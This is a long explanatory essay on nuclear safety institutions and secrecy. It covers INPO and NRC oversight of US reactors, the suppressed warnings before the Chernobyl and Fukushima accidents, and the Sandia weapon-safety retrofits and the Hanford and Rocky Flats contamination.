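Plant managers are more likely to admit a mistake to INPO if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Engineers from other plants can also be blunter in a private report. The AEC's secrecy kept findings from people who could have used them, whereas INPO circulates its findings to every operator. But people who live near a reactor cannot find out how INPO rates it.

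Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, illustrates both effects. INPO had privately criticized its management for years without getting enough change. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year, INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked slowly until the NRC acted, and during those years the plant's neighbours did not know about INPO's criticism.

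A public-interest group, Critical Mass, sued the NRC for incident reports it had received from INPO. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. The NRC had argued that disclosure would make INPO less willing to share. Confidentiality also makes INPO hard to evaluate, since outside researchers cannot check whether plants with poor ratings later have more accidents.

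### Mandatory risk assessment

The AEC's last large contribution to safety research was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which developed probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in 0.04% of power cuts, or once in 50,000 years of operation. But if the generators share a fuel supply that is contaminated 0.2% of the time, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.24%, and the plant would lose all power about once in 8,300 years. The fuel supply accounts for most of the danger, so cleaning it would help more than buying a third generator that used the same fuel.

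The 1975 study found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had dominated the hearings. Its overall risk figures were much less certain. According to Dubin and Rothwell, the study's best estimate of the chance of a meltdown was 0.005% a year for each reactor, and the NRC later raised this to 0.03%. With 100 reactors, the higher figure implies about a 45% chance of at least one meltdown in 20 years.

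In 1988, the NRC required every operator to carry out such an assessment of its own plant. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions* analyzes more than 25,000 monthly event reports from 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998. It finds that safety-related disruptions fell by between 8% and 27% a month after operators submitted their assessments. Events of a kind that had happened before fell by 42%, which suggests that the assessments helped operators learn from earlier problems.

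The study compares each reactor with its own past and allows for general trends. But the requirement applied to every operator, so there was no lasting comparison group, and operators may have made other improvements at about the same time. Operators that had completed an assessment before the order also kept improving between 1990 and 1995. The study takes this as a sign that repeating an assessment can help, but it could equally mean that something else was making all the plants safer.

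### Who deserves the credit

Public and private bodies both contributed to most of the work that might have made American reactors safer.

| Work | Who organized or required it | Who mainly paid | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling tests | AEC, then NRC | Federal government | Contractors at government sites |
| Risk assessment method | AEC, then NRC | Federal government | University, laboratory and government experts |
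| Assessments of individual plants | NRC | Plant owners | Owners' staff and consultants |
| Confidential inspections | INPO | Plant owners | INPO staff and engineers from other plants |
| Analysis of incidents | NRC and INPO, separately | Federal government and plant owners | Staff of both |

Safety improved a great deal. Benson finds that a typical reactor reported 97% fewer events in 2020 than it had in 1984. Newer reactors reported no fewer events than older ones, so most of the improvement came from changes at existing plants. Changes in reporting rules could explain some of the decline, but the main revision took effect in 2001, after the steepest drop.

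During those years, every reactor had the same federal regulator and every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare plants with only one of them. The NRC and INPO also relied on each other. The NRC's power to close plants gave utilities a reason to police themselves, and INPO could pass on lessons that operators might not have volunteered to a regulator. If a plant replaced a faulty valve in 1992, it might have done so because of an INPO report about another plant, a risk assessment required by the NRC, or the owner's wish to avoid a costly shutdown. The event reports would show that the valve had stopped failing, but not which of these had prompted the repair.

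## Warnings withheld before Chernobyl and Fukushima

Before the two worst nuclear power plant accidents, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, engineers had found hazards that the operators left uncorrected. A Soviet ministry ran Chernobyl, while Fukushima Daiichi belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a firm owned by private shareholders. Both operators were under pressure from output targets and costs but not from rivals, because Soviet power stations worked to a state plan and TEPCO had a near-monopoly around Tokyo.

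### How an emergency stop could speed up a reactor

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, gives the fullest account of the Soviet warnings. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group (INSAG) wrote it, and it includes a 1991 investigation that the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg led for the Soviet regulator. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl and may have wanted to defend its staff, but his commission cites dated letters and test reports from the reactor's designers.

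Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. Its core was a stack of graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Water flowed through tubes in the stack to cool the fuel, and also absorbed some neutrons. When more of the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction could speed up and boil still more water.

Operators slowed the reaction by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons, which took 18 seconds to insert fully. A length of graphite hung below each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up until the absorbing part of the rod arrived.

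The danger depended on the "reactivity margin", roughly the number of fully inserted control rods that would absorb as many neutrons as all the rods then in the core. Calculations after the accident show what an emergency stop would do at different margins.

| Margin | Effect of an emergency stop |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strong slowing |
| About 15 rods | Only weak slowing in the first six seconds |
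| 7 rods | The reaction speeds up during the first eight seconds |

### The accident at Leningrad

The first RBMK started up near Leningrad in 1973. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the accident there on the night of 30 November 1975, mostly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core. Waiting for it to decay would have taken a day or two, so the crew pulled out nearly all the control rods and restarted the reactor. Only one part of the core became active again, and it overheated. A fuel tube burst, and workers later had to remove almost a hundred damaged fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

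The crew broke the operating rules. Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on the shift, blames the crew's hurry to recover lost output and keep their bonuses, and says other crews had often restarted the same reactor safely. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the tube. Shteynberg's commission doubted this because in 1976 the weapons ministry's own experts had called for a faster emergency shutdown system, which would not have fixed a badly made tube.

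Engineers switched to more enriched fuel, added automatic controls for separate parts of the core, and required operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods. They did not install the faster shutdown system before 1986.

The Leningrad plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made the country's nuclear weapons, while the Ministry of Energy was preparing to run Chernobyl. The weapons ministry did not let Energy Ministry staff read the findings of the accident inquiry. Vitaly Borets, a Chernobyl engineer training at Leningrad, asked to see the control room log the day after the accident, but the plant's director had forbidden staff to share it with people from the Energy Ministry. On 1 December, before the inquiry had begun, the Soviet government approved two more RBMKs for Chernobyl.

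Staff at Chernobyl did receive the 15-rod rule, but not the reason for it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, staff there and at other plants thought it was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that the rule also affected whether the emergency stop would work.

### The 1983 tests

In November and December 1983, physicists starting up two new RBMK reactors measured the effect of lowering the control rods. The reactors were one at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded less than two and a half years later.

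The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific adviser, wrote on 23 December that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Later proposals included redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number that operators could fully withdraw. In February 1984, the institute that designed the reactor told all RBMK plants that it intended to set this limit at 150 rods, with the others inserted at least half a metre into the core. Nobody added the limit to the operating procedures or explained the danger to the operators.

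The limit would have been a poor safeguard anyway. Unit 4 had 211 rods, so 61 would have had to stay half a metre inside a core seven metres high. Together, those 61 would have equalled about four fully inserted rods (61 × 0.5 ÷ 7). Shteynberg's commission calculated three to five, far below the existing minimum of 15.

The designers had written to the plants, so secrecy does not explain this failure. INSAG attributes it to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The Soviet Union also had no independent regulator to insist on a repair. Until 1984, the committee that supervised reactor safety was part of the weapons ministry, which was responsible for the reactor's design. In 1975, the committee approved a safety report for Unit 4 that did not list the ways the design broke Soviet safety rules.

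The KGB, the Soviet security service, also collected warnings. In August 1984, Colonel M.A. Turko told the KGB office near Chernobyl that joints between zirconium and steel tubes had ruptured at the station, which had kept running because it supplied the grid of the European Soviet Union (*Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, 1984). Engineers at Leningrad had prevented such ruptures by adding a sleeve to the joint. Turko's letter concerned faults other than the rods, but it shows that a repair used at one state plant had not spread to another.

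### The explosion and the official explanation

On the night of 25 April 1986, Unit 4's staff prepared to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The reactor's power fell almost to zero, and xenon built up, as it had at Leningrad. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise the power again and ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. The margin was well below 15 rods, although the operators probably did not know its value. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

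At 1:23 a.m., an operator pressed the emergency stop button, and the reactor exploded seconds later. INSAG considers the lowering of the control rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" in the power surge, but does not claim to know exactly what started it. It still harshly criticizes the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition.

In July 1986, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, that the staff's mistakes were the main cause of the Chernobyl accident but that serious design flaws had made them worse. *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (National Security Archive, 1986) also records the chemist Valery Legasov saying that the reactor's weak spot had been known for 15 years. Efim Slavsky, the weapons minister, called the RBMK, Chernobyl's reactor type, "a durable,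 good reactor". According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), Shcherbina reported 381 emergency shutdowns at RBMK stations during the previous five-year plan and named Slavsky's ministry among those responsible.

In August 1986, Soviet experts led by Legasov told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an unlikely series of violations. The experts did not mention the effect of the control rods. Western analysts appear to have been the first to suggest it publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it only in 1987.

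### Hidden inspection records at Tokyo Electric

TEPCO hid safety information for commercial reasons. In 2000, Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected its reactors for General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed cracks. Officials gave TEPCO his name and took two years to make the case public. In 2002, TEPCO admitted that its staff had falsified inspection records in the 1980s and 1990s. Its chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

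Another case came to light in 2007, after the regulator ordered utilities to search their records. In 1978, control rods slipped out of position at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 3 during a shutdown, and a chain reaction ran for about seven hours. TEPCO told no one outside the company. In 1999, rods slipped in a similar way at a reactor owned by Hokuriku Electric, another private utility, which also hid the incident until 2007. An incident-sharing system like the one American utilities set up after Three Mile Island could have warned Hokuriku years before its own incident.

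### The 15.7-metre estimate

The tsunami warning began with a government panel of seismologists, which concluded in July 2002 that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off northeastern Japan, including the stretch near Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. The panel estimated the chance for any one stretch at about 6% over 30 years, or 0.2% a year. Fukushima Daiichi's four oldest reactors stood 10 metres above the sea, and TEPCO had planned for waves of about 6 metres.

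In early 2008, engineers at a TEPCO subsidiary used the panel's assessment to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. In June, TEPCO's engineers presented this estimate to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and taken about four years to build. In July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further. TEPCO did not give the regulator the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

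TEPCO had a reasonable case for more study, because experts disagreed about the panel's assessment. But it could have fitted watertight doors or put spare batteries and generators on higher ground while it waited, and it did neither. At 0.2% a year, the chance of such an earthquake during the 32 months between Muto's decision and the tsunami was about 0.5%. A manager who delayed would almost always have seemed right, which makes it easy to keep asking for another study.

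On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Tsunami waves that reached about 15 metres at the site then flooded backup generators and electrical panels, and three reactors melted down.

### The parliamentary inquiry and the courts

Japan's parliament appointed ten people from outside the nuclear industry to investigate. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that TEPCO and its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant. The agency knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but did not order any. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power.

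Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* reports that the commission called this relationship regulatory capture. The Common Dreams article *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission's finding that regulators and TEPCO's managers had "deliberately postponed decisions". The Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* quotes its description of TEPCO's management as "bureaucratic, lacking autonomy and a sense of responsibility".

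The courts have mostly been more lenient. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, after finding that they could have prevented the disaster with due care. In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the order. The judges held that the long-term tsunami predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders who had sued said they would appeal. In a separate criminal case, courts at every level acquitted the executives.

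These rulings don't refute the commission's conclusions, because the High Court asked whether the predictions were strong enough to make the executives personally liable, while the commission asked whether TEPCO and its regulator had handled a known risk responsibly. Predictions that are too uncertain to create legal liability can still justify precautions such as waterproof doors.

Japan's Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable to the Fukushima disaster's victims, as the antinuclear group CNIC reports in *News Watch*. The majority reasoned that the earthquake and tsunami were much larger than the assessment had predicted, so a seawall based on it would probably not have kept the water out. A wall begun in 2008 would also have been unfinished in March 2011. The 2008 estimate gave TEPCO good reason to act, but it doesn't prove that a seawall would have saved the plant.

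### Other plants with the same kind of owner

The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. It belonged to Tohoku Electric, another private utility with the same regulator as TEPCO. When Tohoku planned the plant in the late 1960s, its experts expected waves of about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, argued for much higher ground because of a great tsunami in 869, and the company built at 14.8 metres. It later studied sand that the 869 tsunami had left inland, published the results in 1990, and strengthened the bank facing the sea. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the plant less than a metre above the tsunami. Onagawa lost some equipment, but all three reactors shut down safely, and more than 300 local people took shelter at the plant.

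Private ownership therefore cannot by itself explain what TEPCO did. Geography may explain part of the difference, since Onagawa's coast had suffered deadly tsunamis in 1896 and 1933, while Fukushima's had no comparable disaster on record. Tohoku also chose the height before building, whereas TEPCO would have had to spend money on a running plant and admit that its earlier safety claims were wrong.

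Japan Atomic Power, which is owned mostly by private utilities, faced a choice closer to TEPCO's 2008 decision at Tokai No. 2, a reactor south of Fukushima. After the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the company raised the wall around the reactor's seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The work was nearly complete when a tsunami of about 5.4 metres hit in 2011. Water got in through an unsealed opening and disabled one pump, but the other two kept running and cooled the backup generators. The project was much smaller than a seawall for Fukushima Daiichi would have been, but it shows that a private operator could act on a new estimate within a few years.

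State owners also differed in their safety precautions. Finland's state-owned power company bought Soviet reactors of a different type from Chernobyl's for its Loviisa plant, but added Western control systems and a containment building. Legasov told the Politburo that an international meeting had just ranked Loviisa's performance as the best in the world.

### Separating the four causes

| Possible cause | Soviet Union | Japan |
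|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | Strong evidence after the Leningrad accident, weaker after the 1983 tests | Little evidence |
| Commercial secrecy | Not relevant | Strong evidence for inspection records, partial for the tsunami estimate |
| Production pressure | Strong evidence | Likely, but disputed |
| No independent regulator | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |

Secrecy mattered most where outsiders had no other way to learn of a hazard. Borets could not have worked out the cause of the Leningrad accident from public information. In Japan, anyone could read the 2002 earthquake assessment, and the regulator could have ordered TEPCO to calculate the wave height or done so itself. TEPCO made delay easier by not disclosing its own calculation, but the regulator already knew enough to ask for tsunami protection.

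Production pressure influenced the RBMK from the start. The planners of Chernobyl compared three reactor types and found the RBMK the worst on engineering and economic grounds, but chose it because its equipment was easier to get. The designers accepted the reactor's dangerous response to steam to get more energy from each load of fuel. They also planned for the emergency system to reduce power gradually in most accidents, because a sudden complete shutdown would disturb the electricity grid.

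An earthquake in July 2007 had closed all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest plant, and the company had just reported its first annual loss in 28 years. A TEPCO manager later told prosecutors that executives feared they might have to close Fukushima Daiichi as well if they accepted the new estimate. The executives said they wanted more reliable science before acting.

The lack of an independent regulator looks like the most important cause the two countries shared. In each, officials whose ministry wanted more nuclear power had also approved the existing plants, so a demand for repairs would have exposed their own mistakes. But Onagawa and Tokai No. 2 had the same weak regulator as Fukushima Daiichi, so a careful operator could sometimes make up for weak regulation.

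### What changed afterwards

The Soviet Union quickly adopted most of the missing technical repairs. Within about six weeks, it announced that it would add neutron absorbers to the cores of RBMKs and double the minimum margin to 30 rods. Engineers later replaced the rods and added an emergency system that worked in 2.5 seconds. Shteynberg's commission points out that people had proposed similar repairs before the accident. In 1989, operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to exchange incident reports and inspect each other's plants. Reform of the Soviet regulator was slower, and in 1991 the commission found that the regulator still had no legal basis and too little money and staff.

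In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the economy ministry and can make old plants meet new standards. Reactors must now be protected against a larger tsunami before they can restart, and Onagawa's seawall stands 29 metres above sea level.

TEPCO could not pay for the disaster, and in 2012 the government took a majority of its voting shares. Its safety problems continued under state control. In 2021, the new regulator barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because intruder detectors had been broken for long periods and a worker had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The ban lasted until December 2023.

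## Safety research inside the US nuclear weapons programme

The US government funded research on nuclear weapon safety throughout its arms race with the Soviet Union. By 1972, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a government-owned site in New Mexico, had worked out how to make a fire or crash much less likely to set off a bomb. They warned in 1974 that older weapons lacked this protection, but the Air Force kept one of the most worrying of these, a missile, on alert until June 1990.

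### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt paid for the early work on the atomic bomb from special funds he could spend without a vote in Congress. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, argues that secrecy hid a rise in the project's cost from an estimated $400 million to about $2 billion. Secrecy also left wartime policy on the bomb to fewer than a dozen people, who gave little thought to the long-term consequences.

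The project's scientists studied one extreme danger despite the secrecy of their work. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Fellow physicist Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, and colleagues kept checking until after the first bomb test in 1945. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) includes this episode among those that may help developers of other powerful technologies.

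Secrecy made the factories more dangerous. Workers enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that a chain reaction needs much less uranium when the uranium is dissolved in water. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a colleague from Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, found them handling solutions in a way that would become dangerous as the uranium grew more enriched. The Army had wanted to tell the workers as little as possible, and the plant changed its methods only after Los Alamos insisted on explaining the danger.

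### The accidents and the 1968 standards

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary explosive as well as nuclear material. Safety engineers mainly aimed to ensure that an accident that set off the ordinary explosive would not cause a significant nuclear explosion, and that a fire, a crash or stray electricity would never trigger the weapon's firing system. The weapon also had to work if the president ordered its use. In *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, Brewer (2018) sums up the demands for reliability and safety as "always" and "never".

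In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about 4 megatons each. Sandia's reports on the accident (National Security Archive, 2022) show that one bomb went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. A switch in the "safe" position prevented a detonation. B-52s carrying nuclear bombs also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes, conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

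The website President and the Bomb lists 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, but by the formula for clean records, that result is consistent with a chance of one as high as 9% per accident. The record is even weaker evidence of safety than this figure suggests, because many of the early bombs had no nuclear core in place when they crashed.

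In 1968, the Pentagon set standards far stricter than any accident record could confirm. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces them:

- In a fire, crash or other accident, the chance that a weapon's firing system would cause a nuclear detonation had to be no more than one in a million.
- In normal storage and handling, the limit was one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
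- If the ordinary explosive went off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT had to be no more than one in a million.

In the same year, the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. No American weapon scattered plutonium in an accident between then and 1990. Ending the constant flights probably explains more of that improvement than research does, since few weapons had new safety systems until the late 1970s.

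### Sandia's safety system

After the Thule crash, Sandia set up a weapon safety department under William Stevens, an engineer. In his history of the work, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) criticizes some of his own managers as well as the Pentagon, but he was a participant and usually takes Sandia's side.

Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would fail. They found that heat could char a circuit board until it conducted electricity instead of blocking it, so nobody could assume that a damaged weapon was harmless.

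Engineers in the US nuclear weapons programme put the electrical parts essential for detonation behind a barrier, with two devices called "strong links" controlling access through it. One responds only to a coded signal from the operator, and the other only to motion like that of a real flight. The weapon also contains a "weak link", a part that is needed for detonation and fails early in a fire. With this design, the engineers did not have to predict how every damaged part would behave.

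If each of the two strong links has at most one chance in 1,000 of failing in an accident, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million. A very hot fire could destroy both at once, so the weak link has to fail before they do.

The weapons laboratories also developed an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. It has about two-thirds the energy per pound of the conventional kind, so a warhead needs more of it.

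Steady funding helped Sandia keep this work going. Stevens writes that spending on weapons research stayed fairly constant in real terms for decades after 1958, and that most of his colleagues expected to spend their careers on it. Pentagon officials, by contrast, usually moved on after a few years. In 1977, the Pentagon office responsible for nuclear weapons cut its safety staff from three officers to one.

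### The delay in fixing older weapons

Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, wanted to add the new system to older bombs. In February 1974, two Sandia vice-presidents opposed the idea. They argued that it would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that advanced research was a better use of the money.

That November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the warning to the AEC in writing. He recommended retiring or retrofitting seven types of aircraft-carried weapon by 1985 and replacing four others. Until then, he wrote, the Air Force should keep these weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it. Officials responded mostly by asking for more studies. By 1990, Sandia had shown its burned circuit boards to about 5,000 people.

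New weapons were easier to change than older ones. Sandia National Laboratories first used the full system in a bomb that entered service in 1977, and has applied it to every design since. For older weapons, the Pentagon said in March 1979 that it would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with making new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofit programmes, asked for more study of ten weapon systems and excluded 17. In April 1980, Sandia's president told a House committee that the budget had no money for the retrofit programme. Work on the older weapons began in 1984, 11 years after engineers had identified the technical means.

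The armed services prioritised explosive power, range and readiness, and thought that existing designs and careful handling made weapons safe enough. Some officers took the warnings as an insult. When Sandia's staff called an earlier safety device a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof-off" personnel. Harold Smith, a consultant to the Air Force, also objected on technical grounds, arguing that fire would short-circuit a weapon and so disable it. Sandia's engineers thought the effect of fire was unpredictable.

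Waiting for new weapons instead of retrofitting old ones could save money, but only if the new weapons were built. In December 1977, the government cancelled one new bomb, the B77, because it cost too much. Lawrence Livermore, a rival weapons laboratory in California, blamed Sandia's safety system for the expense, although later reviews attributed it to the bomb's many new technologies. Few figures for the cost of retrofits are public, but the House committee's experts later called the electrical safety system relatively simple and inexpensive.

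Sandia worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried while on alert beside runways. A fire during an engine-start drill could have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear detonation. In September 1980, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from its weapons. The Air Force then improved its firefighting and changed its engine-start routines, but kept the missile on alert.

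### A senator's visit and a newspaper story

In 1988, a review panel warned the Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work, that "attention to safety has waned". In early 1989, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter about the missile. He softened its wording and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had proposed, to protect relations with the department, but received no answer.

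That April, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague. He heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the problem with the energy secretary. In spring 1990, the directors of the three weapons laboratories expressed concern to Congress, and in May, the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided not to take the missile off alert. On 8 June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered it taken off alert.

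A joint study by the two departments confirmed in July that the missile was not safe enough. Cheney had acted before the study was finished, which suggests publicity mattered more than new evidence. The Cold War was also ending, so the Air Force could more easily do without the missile.

### The Drell panel

The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. They reported in December 1990 that 52% of American weapons had the modern electrical safety system and only 25% had the safer explosive. They saw no technical reason for further delay. New three-dimensional computer calculations had also shown that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear detonation was more likely than designers had believed.

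The panel wanted every weapon to have the electrical system, and every aircraft-carried weapon to have the safer explosive and a fire-resistant casing for its plutonium. It recommended independent "red teams" to search for flaws, and an advisory committee reporting directly to the defense and energy secretaries. It said that anyone who wanted to deploy a weapon should have to show that it was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. The panel also wanted to keep two competing design teams, at Los Alamos and Livermore, because the calculations were so difficult that each team needed the other to check its work.

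In 1983, the Navy chose conventional explosive for the new warhead on its Trident II submarine missile to preserve the missile's range with a full load. With the safer explosive, the Navy would have had to accept about 10% less range, seven warheads instead of eight, or a modestly smaller yield from each. The panel later asked for a review of the design. The Navy kept the warhead, and a refurbished version that entered production in 2021 still uses conventional explosive.

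Elsewhere, the danger fell quickly. Cheney made the SRAM-A's removal permanent, and in September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, credits weapon retirements with resolving much of what had worried the panel. The end of the Cold War therefore removed much of the danger that the retrofit programme had failed to address. In 1994, however, officials merged a separate weapon safety committee into a more general one, and Stevens thought that safety reviews lost independence and expertise as a result.

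### Secrecy and outside pressure

Sandia's engineers could do this research in secret because they had accident reports, real weapon parts and a steady budget. Secrecy limited the research less than it limited who could press the government to use the results. For more than 15 years, the engineers mostly had to persuade officials who had approved the weapons or would have to pay for the repairs. The government took the missile off alert less than 14 months after Glenn's visit.

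Some secrecy was justified, since a detailed list of a weapon's weaknesses could help a saboteur. But the Drell panel described the main problems publicly and put sensitive details in a classified section, so the government could probably have done the same much earlier. Stevens wrote a less sensitive version of his history so that more people could read it, but the Department of Energy raised its classification. The National Security Archive requested the history in 2014 and published a redacted version in 2022.

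### The role of private contractors

Contractors operate Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, so most of the people who did this federally funded research were not federal employees. A subsidiary of AT&T, the telephone company, managed Sandia without a fee from 1949 to 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary manages it today. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore.

AT&T had no profit at Sandia to protect, which may have made it easier for engineers to report bad news. But Sandia still depended on the government, as Welber's softened letter shows.

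Contractors also stood to lose less from an accident than an ordinary firm would. DuPont built the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State for a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover its losses. Later contractors had similar protection under the Price-Anderson Act, which also covers civilian reactors. In 1988, Congress allowed the Department of Energy to fine contractors that broke nuclear safety rules, but exempted the organizations then running Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore.

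### Hanford and Rocky Flats

The production plants had a much worse safety record than the weapon designers. Hanford made plutonium, and Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped it into weapon parts. The AEC, and later the Department of Energy, set safety rules for these plants and inspected them while also demanding more output. An accidental nuclear explosion would have threatened the whole weapons programme, but waste leaking into the ground mostly harmed neighbours and future taxpayers. The people in charge therefore had less reason to study the waste or act on what they learned.

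In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind did not find out until 1986, when the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of old records under public pressure. Hanford also stored liquid waste in underground tanks, many with only one steel liner. In 1973, one tank leaked about 115,000 gallons over several weeks before staff realized it was leaking.

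In September 1957, plutonium caught fire at Rocky Flats inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. The fire spread through plastic panels and destroyed filters meant to keep plutonium out of the outside air. In May 1969, a fire that began in a similar way did far more damage, partly because the plant had not fully acted on the lesson of the 1957 fire and still had a great deal of combustible material around the glove boxes.

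After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in nearby Boulder, tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. The AEC confirmed the contamination but attributed most of it to drums of waste oil that had leaked for years. An outsider could do useful safety research in this case without access to secrets, because the plutonium had spread beyond the site.

### Outside enforcement

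In 1984, a federal court ruled that hazardous waste law applied to a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, which weakened the Department of Energy's claim to regulate itself. On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Plutonium work there stopped later that year. In 1992, Rockwell, the private contractor that had run the plant, pleaded guilty to ten offences and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The Department of Energy, which owned the plant and supervised the work, was not charged. This is another example of the weaker penalties that public bodies often face.

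Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the weapons plants an independent reviewer. Its experts inspect sites and publish recommendations, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. The board cannot fine a contractor or close a plant, so it relies mainly on expertise and publicity.

### The cost of cleaning up

Contractors finished the main clean-up at Rocky Flats in 2005, at a cost of about $7 billion. According to GAO's *Hanford Cleanup*, the Department of Energy estimated in 2025 that the remaining work at Hanford would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active clean-up lasting until 2086. The site has about 55 million gallons of waste in 177 tanks. Officials assume that 12 of the 43 older, single-lined tanks in three groups GAO examined are leaking.

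The Department of Energy has spent $65 billion at Hanford, according to Exchange Monitor. Its low estimate for the remaining work rose by $72 billion between 2022 and 2025, while its high estimate fell by about $44 billion. Costs are also rising at other former weapons sites. Nuclear News' *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (2026) reports a combined increase of more than $2 billion for major clean-up construction projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists the department's expected clean-up costs among the government's high-risk areas.

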